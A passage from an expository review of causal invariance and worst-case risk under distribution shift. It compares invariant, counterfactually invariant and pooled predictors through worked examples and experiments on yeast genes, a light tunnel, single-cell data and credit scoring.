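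Let q be the forecast probability of disease for a patient with pain who takes no aspirin. By symmetry, the forecast for a patient with pain who takes aspirin is 1 − q. A healthy patient without aspirin has pain half the time, so the expected Brier loss is q²/2. A healthy patient with aspirin always has pain, so the expected loss is (1 − q)². Patients with the disease give the same two expressions. The hospital's policy determines which expression applies to which patients, so the best q makes them equal, which happens at q = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586. Under log loss, the two expressions are −½·log(1 − q) and −log q, which are equal at q ≈ 0.618. These forecasts match the best responses to the worst-case distributions that van Ommen derives.

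| Forecast | Worst-case Brier risk | Worst-case log loss |
|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| q = 0.586 | 0.172 | 0.535 |
| q = 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.481 |

In Proposition 15, an opponent choosing the worst case can make every excluded covariate uninformative, and the conditional mean is then the best forecast for both losses. Here the opponent chooses a prescription policy, and no policy can do this because pain still depends directly on the disease. The opponent must instead balance how often hard cases occur against how hard they are, and the best balance depends on how the loss penalises errors. The best forecast therefore depends on the loss, even though both losses are strictly consistent for the mean.

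### Counterfactual invariance

An invariant predictor may also not minimise worst-case risk if invariance is defined differently. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) consider a variable Z that should not influence predictions, such as a film's genre when predicting its star rating from the text of a review. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if changing Z, with everything else fixed, would leave every prediction unchanged. This definition constrains the predictions, whereas the definition of an invariant set constrains the distribution of Y.

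Veitch and colleagues allow the non-causal association between Y and Z to vary between environments, but keep the causal relations and the distribution of Y fixed. They prove that the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training risk is not minimax in general. This predictor ignores every part of the text that Z affects, even a part that would help in every environment. For example, an actor's name might signal a good rating in comedies and a bad one in other genres. Genre affects whether the name appears, so the predictor cannot use the name.

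In a slightly modified version of the three-variable example, requiring counterfactual invariance increases the worst-case risk. Let X2 = Y + η + Z, where Z can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 and may depend on the other variables. A counterfactually invariant predictor cannot use X2, so its risk is at least 1, whereas the predictor (X1 + X2)/2 has a risk below 0.58 for every allowed Z. The argument for discarding X2 does not apply here because no environment in this class makes X2 uninformative.

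The counterfactually invariant predictor is minimax for squared error and log loss under further conditions. The main condition is that the parts of the covariates affected by Z give no additional information about Y once Z and the unaffected parts are known. Veitch and colleagues also require that no value of Z determines Y, and they impose conditions that depend on whether the covariates cause Y or Y causes the covariates.

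Their method can still help when the association with Z changes. In one experiment they predicted whether readers had found a product review helpful, with the review's sentiment as Z. Sentiment and helpfulness matched in 30% of the training reviews. An ordinary classifier did worse than chance when the two matched in 80% of the test reviews. Classifiers trained with a penalty that encouraged counterfactual invariance were more accurate under such shifts, but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

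## Experiments in which the interventions are known

The proofs establish whether f_S minimises worst-case risk under their assumptions. Experiments can show whether a forecaster can find an invariant set from data, how well a fitted version of f_S performs, and whether real interventions resemble those in the theorems. Experiments are most informative when the researchers chose or recorded the interventions.

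### Searching for an invariant set

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues first tested their search procedure on simulated data with three parents of Y and three other covariates that depended on Y. The strength of that dependence differed between environments, and each environment had 4,000 observations. With more than four training environments, the search found an invariant set and predicted with lower error than pooling in new environments. With more than five, it predicted as well as a regression on the true parents.

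The search tests every subset of the covariates, so its running time grows quickly with the number of covariates. It took 0.07 seconds with 6 covariates and 1.57 seconds with 10, but 30 covariates have over a billion subsets. For such cases, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used a greedy search that adds or removes one covariate at a time. It finished in 1.21 seconds and had the lowest error of the methods compared, although it has no theoretical guarantee.

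A second simulation shows the difference between A1, invariance in training, and A1′, invariance in the test environment. The training interventions acted on zero to three of the non-parents. With no interventions, the search selected all the covariates. With interventions, it dropped the affected covariates in a large share of the 100 runs but usually kept the unaffected ones, including non-parents that were undisturbed in training, as X2 was in the example of the unplugged instrument.

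### Yeast gene deletions

The main test on real data used activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes. The data consisted of 160 samples from undisturbed cells and 1,479 from cells in which biologists had deleted one known gene. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treated the undisturbed samples as one training environment and the pooled deletions as another.

Each problem was to predict the activity of one gene from the others. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues first narrowed the covariates to ten with the Lasso, a standard selection method, then searched for an invariant subset of these. For each of the ten genes with a deletion experiment, they held out that one sample, fitted the predictors to the rest, and predicted the target gene's activity in it.

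In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause of the target. Pooling, which uses all ten genes, worked well on these because a cause still predicts its effect after an intervention. In another 269 problems the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but did not cause it. Pooling did worse on these. Guessing the target's mean activity did comparatively well on them but was one of the weaker methods on the causal problems. The estimated invariant set gave reasonable predictions in both groups. It performed comparably to a regression given the correct set of genes, which was all ten in the causal problems and all but the deleted gene in the others.

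Rojas-Carulla and colleagues present the errors as box plots, without numerical values, and omit the outliers, which matter most for a claim about worst-case risk. A second comparison partly makes up for this by counting the non-causal problems in which one method's squared error exceeded the other's by a given factor. For every factor, pooling had the larger error by that margin more often than the invariant set did.

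This was a demanding test of A1′ because the training data never included the deletion used for testing. The search had to reject misleading genes based on how other deletions disturbed their relation to the target. But each test used a single sample, so the results describe typical behaviour over many problems, not the risk in any one environment.

### An opponent who chooses the intervention

Kühne and colleagues simulated games in which a forecaster publishes a predictor and an opponent then intervenes. The linear version is

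X1 = 1.1·X2 + 0.3·ε1 + D1

Y = X1 + 0.8·X2 + 0.4·ε_Y

X3 = 1.2·Y + 0.5·ε3

X4 = 1.4·Y + 0.55·X2 + 0.2·ε4 + D4

X5 = 1.3·X4 + 0.2·ε5,

where X2 and the noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The opponent chooses D1 and D4, neither of which may exceed b in size. The parents are X1 and X2, and the stable blanket adds X3, a child of Y that the opponent cannot reach.

Suppose the opponent tries to minimise the average forecast. Against a predictor that uses all five covariates, its best move is to set D1 and D4 to −b. Lowering X1 does not reduce accuracy, because Y falls by the same amount as the forecast, but lowering X4 does, because X4 measures Y precisely in training and has a weight of 0.57 in the predictor. The resulting risk is 0.016 + 0.33·b².

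| Limit b | All covariates | Stable blanket | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.083 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.037 | 0.083 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.083 | 0.16 |

The all-covariate predictor has the lowest risk of the three until b reaches about 0.45, and its risk stays below the parent predictor's until about 0.66. An opponent who instead tries to maximise the squared error can raise the risk at least as much. Kühne and colleagues used neural networks to simulate both kinds of opponent. In both cases, the risk stayed constant for the parents and the stable blanket but rose steeply for all covariates. A trained network may miss the most harmful intervention, so the measured risks are lower bounds on the worst case.

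The results were similar when the change to X4 could also depend on X1 and X3, and when many individuals each chose their own change after seeing their own covariates.

### Fitted functions and finite data

In the linear game, the forecaster used exact conditional means. With finite data the forecaster has only an estimate f̂_S, and its risk under squared error is

R_e(f̂_S) = R_e(f_S) + E_e[(f̂_S(X) − f_S(X))²].

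The last term, the fitting error, comes from the decomposition used in step 5 of the 2018 proof. It is small where training data were plentiful, but an opponent can move the covariates to places where the fit is poor.

In the three-variable example, estimating the slope on X1 as 1.02 instead of 1 adds 0.0004 to the risk in training, but it adds 1 if an intervention sets X1 to 50. If interventions are unbounded, any error in a coefficient makes the worst-case risk unbounded too, so the minimax guarantee for the exact f_PA does not hold for an estimate of it, however large the sample. A useful guarantee for the estimate requires a limit on how far interventions can move the parents.

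Kühne and colleagues measured this effect in a nonlinear game with the same graph. The outcome was

Y = sin(X1) + 0.8·X2 + 0.5·X1·X2 + 0.4·ε_Y,

and the forecaster fitted neural networks to 50,000 observations. The exact parent predictor has a risk of 0.16 under every intervention. The fitted one had a slightly higher risk at b = 1 than at b = 0.25, and fitting error accounted for the whole increase.

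The fitted stable-blanket predictor's error also increased with b, but about 80% of the increase would have occurred even with a perfect fit. In this model X3 equals tanh(1.2·Y) + 0.45·Y² plus noise. This curve is flat near Y = −0.7, so X3 carries little information about Y there. The opponent lowered X1 for most observations, which moved Y towards that region.

The curves for the parents and the stable blanket became flatter as the training sample grew from 1,000 to 4,000 and then 50,000 observations. The predictor that used all covariates remained sensitive to interventions, because more training data cannot correct for a relation that later changes.

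### A light tunnel and a wrong graph

Kühne and colleagues ran their physical experiment with a light tunnel, a computer-controlled device in which a lamp of adjustable colour shines past three pairs of sensors. Each pair has one infrared and one visible-light sensor. The outcome Y is 1 if the first infrared reading exceeds 12,500 and 0 otherwise. The covariates are the lamp's red, green and blue settings and the readings from the second and third pairs.

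After recording Y, the device changed the brightness of a small infrared light and the angle of a polarising filter, which affect only the third pair. In one training environment, these settings did not depend on Y. In the other two, the device made the light brighter and turned the filter further when Y = 1. A high infrared reading at the third position was therefore a good predictor of Y = 1 in training.

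The opponent could choose among up to 49 environments and aimed for the lowest average forecast. In 30 of the 49, the response of the light, the filter or both was reversed relative to training. Kühne and colleagues ordered the environments by their distance from a reference environment similar to the training ones, and reported results only for opponents who could choose from at most the nearest 24. Only five of those 24 contain a reversal, each at the weakest of six intensities, so the published results do not cover the most damaging interventions.

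Even so, the opponent could lower the all-covariate predictor's average forecast, and when many environments were available, that predictor had the highest error. The opponent had almost no influence on the predictors that ignored the third pair.

The experiment also exposed an error in the assumed graph. Published information about the device suggested that the sensors respond to the lamp but share no other cause. If so, the readings at the first two positions would be independent given the lamp's colour, and the stable blanket would contain only the three colour settings. Tests on the pooled training data rejected this independence, with p-values below 0.001. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light. With this cause added to the graph, the stable blanket also includes the second pair of sensors.

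Stabilised classification, which does not use the graph, selected the same set. It averages the predictors from all subsets that pass tests of both invariance and accuracy. Of the 128 subsets, only the one made up of the colours and the second pair passed both. The resulting predictor had the lowest error, or tied for it, when the opponent could choose from five or more environments. The predictor that used only the colours had a higher error in the reference environment.

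Using the wrong graph reduced accuracy here but not robustness, because the colours are an invariant set under either graph. A graph that wrongly implied the opponent could not affect the third pair would have been more dangerous. Theorem 5 does not cover this result, because the theorem assumes there are no hidden variables. If background light reaches every sensor, the third pair probably remains informative about Y even when the device does not alter it. In that case, none of the 49 environments meets the exact definition of a strong intervention.

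### Strong shifts in single-cell data

Gene-editing experiments on individual cells allow a test with hidden confounding and many new environments. In *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method*, Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2026) predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. They trained on 11,485 undisturbed cells and on nine environments of 100 to 550 cells each, every one with an intervention on one of the nine covariate genes. More than 400 other environments had interventions on genes outside the set of ten. From these, they selected the 50 in which the joint distribution of the ten genes differed most from the training data.

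Their method, DIV, uses the environment label as an instrument and estimates the whole distribution of the outcome under an intervention on the covariates. HSIC-X, DeepGMM and the linear control function are other instrumental-variable methods. Engression is a flexible regression method that does not separate causation from correlation. The table gives mean squared errors over the 50 environments, averaged over ten runs.

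| Method | Median environment | 95% quantile | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIV | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| HSIC-X | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| DeepGMM | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Engression | 0.63 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Linear control function | 7.41 | 9.92 | 12.85 |

Three of the causal methods had much lower errors than engression in both the median and the worst environment, as one would expect if strong shifts favour the causal function. The linear control function also aims at the causal function, but it did far worse than engression, probably because nine environment labels could not identify its coefficients reliably.

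Holovchak and colleagues also refitted each method nine times, leaving out one intervention environment each time, and measured how much its predictions changed. DIV was the most stable, with a score of 0.50, compared with 5.31 for DeepGMM and 20.57 for engression. Yet DeepGMM had the lowest worst-case error, so choosing the most stable method would not have minimised that error.

The experiment tests the argument about hidden confounders more directly than the argument for excluding effects of Y. Holovchak and colleagues chose an outcome gene that seemed to have little influence on the other nine, so there were few effects of Y to exclude. The test interventions may also have broken the assumptions, because a hidden gene could act directly on the outcome gene. The selection of environments may have favoured such cases, since it ranked them by changes in all ten genes, including the outcome.

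### A few labelled outcomes

Sometimes a forecaster has a few outcomes from the environment of interest. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out when these are enough to choose among candidate sets of covariates. The aim is then to predict well in that environment, not to minimise the worst-case risk over a class of environments.

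In their example, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, and X3 and X4 are separate noisy readings of Y. All noise terms have variance 1. The new environment shifts X1, X2 and X3 by t but leaves X4 alone. Predictors fitted to plentiful training data then have these risks:

| Covariates used | Risk in the new environment | At t = 1 | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 (the parents) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X2, X4 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
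| all four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| X1 only | 2 + t² | 3 | 11 |

Suppose the training environments differ only in X1. Invariant causal prediction then returns {X1}, the worst choice in the table. The search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues would return all four covariates, since every set containing X1 passes the invariance test and the full set has the lowest training error. Predicting from all four is the best choice when t is below 1.22, but the risk of doing so grows without limit as t increases.

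Labelled outcomes from the new environment can show which of two candidate predictors has the lower risk there. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed to benefit from the better predictor is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in risk. With fewer, every method has, for some distributions, a fixed chance of an excess risk of at least Δ/8. In the example, the predictor that uses all four covariates and the one that uses {X1, X2, X4} differ in risk by 0.06 at t = 1 and 0.83 at t = 3, so the smaller shift requires about 15 times as many outcomes. A wrong choice at the smaller shift also adds correspondingly less risk.

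Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled outcomes has a weaker guarantee, which requires a number of them proportional to 1/Δ². The procedure of Kostin and colleagues first discards candidates whose predictions are far from those of a regression fitted only to the new outcomes, and returns that regression if no candidates are left. Otherwise, it repeatedly combines the remaining candidates and discards those far from the combination. This protects the forecaster from doing much worse than if they had ignored the training data.

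The guarantee applies to linear predictors of bounded variables. It requires slightly more labelled outcomes than covariates, up to a constant factor. Causal knowledge helps most when shifts are large, because the candidates then differ clearly in risk.

### Shifts that nobody designed

Most datasets come from environments that differ for unknown reasons. For example, the School dataset is a benchmark of pupils' exam scores in which each school is an environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found no gain over pooling on this dataset, but they do not report the errors.

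Nastl and Hardt (2024) made a broader comparison on 16 tabular prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Models that used all the covariates were more accurate in new domains than models restricted to covariates judged to be causal. Reddy and colleagues later offered hidden confounding as an explanation. Kostin and colleagues give two other reasons why ordinary training often does better than causal methods on realistic benchmarks: the training data may not identify an invariant set, and an invariant set may predict weakly in the environment tested. These results do not contradict the theorem, because a minimax predictor can be outperformed in every environment that a benchmark contains, as X1 is in the three-variable example whenever the instrument's shifts have a mean square below 2. The comparison suggests that the differences between these domains seldom resemble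 strong interventions on the effects of Y, but, like the results of Reddy and colleagues, it does not show which explanation is right.

Consumer lending provides a real case much closer to the theorem's setting. Credit scores in the United States have traditionally counted accounts on which the applicant is only an authorised user. Kühne and colleagues describe how companies exploit this by adding applicants, for a fee, to a stranger's well-kept account, which improves the applicant's record without making them more likely to repay. By one estimate, a single added account moves 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit-quality group. Excluding authorised-user accounts does not significantly change overall accuracy, but it significantly reduces accuracy for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own. In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced that its next model would exclude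 these accounts, but after warnings that this might violate lending rules, it reduced their weight instead.
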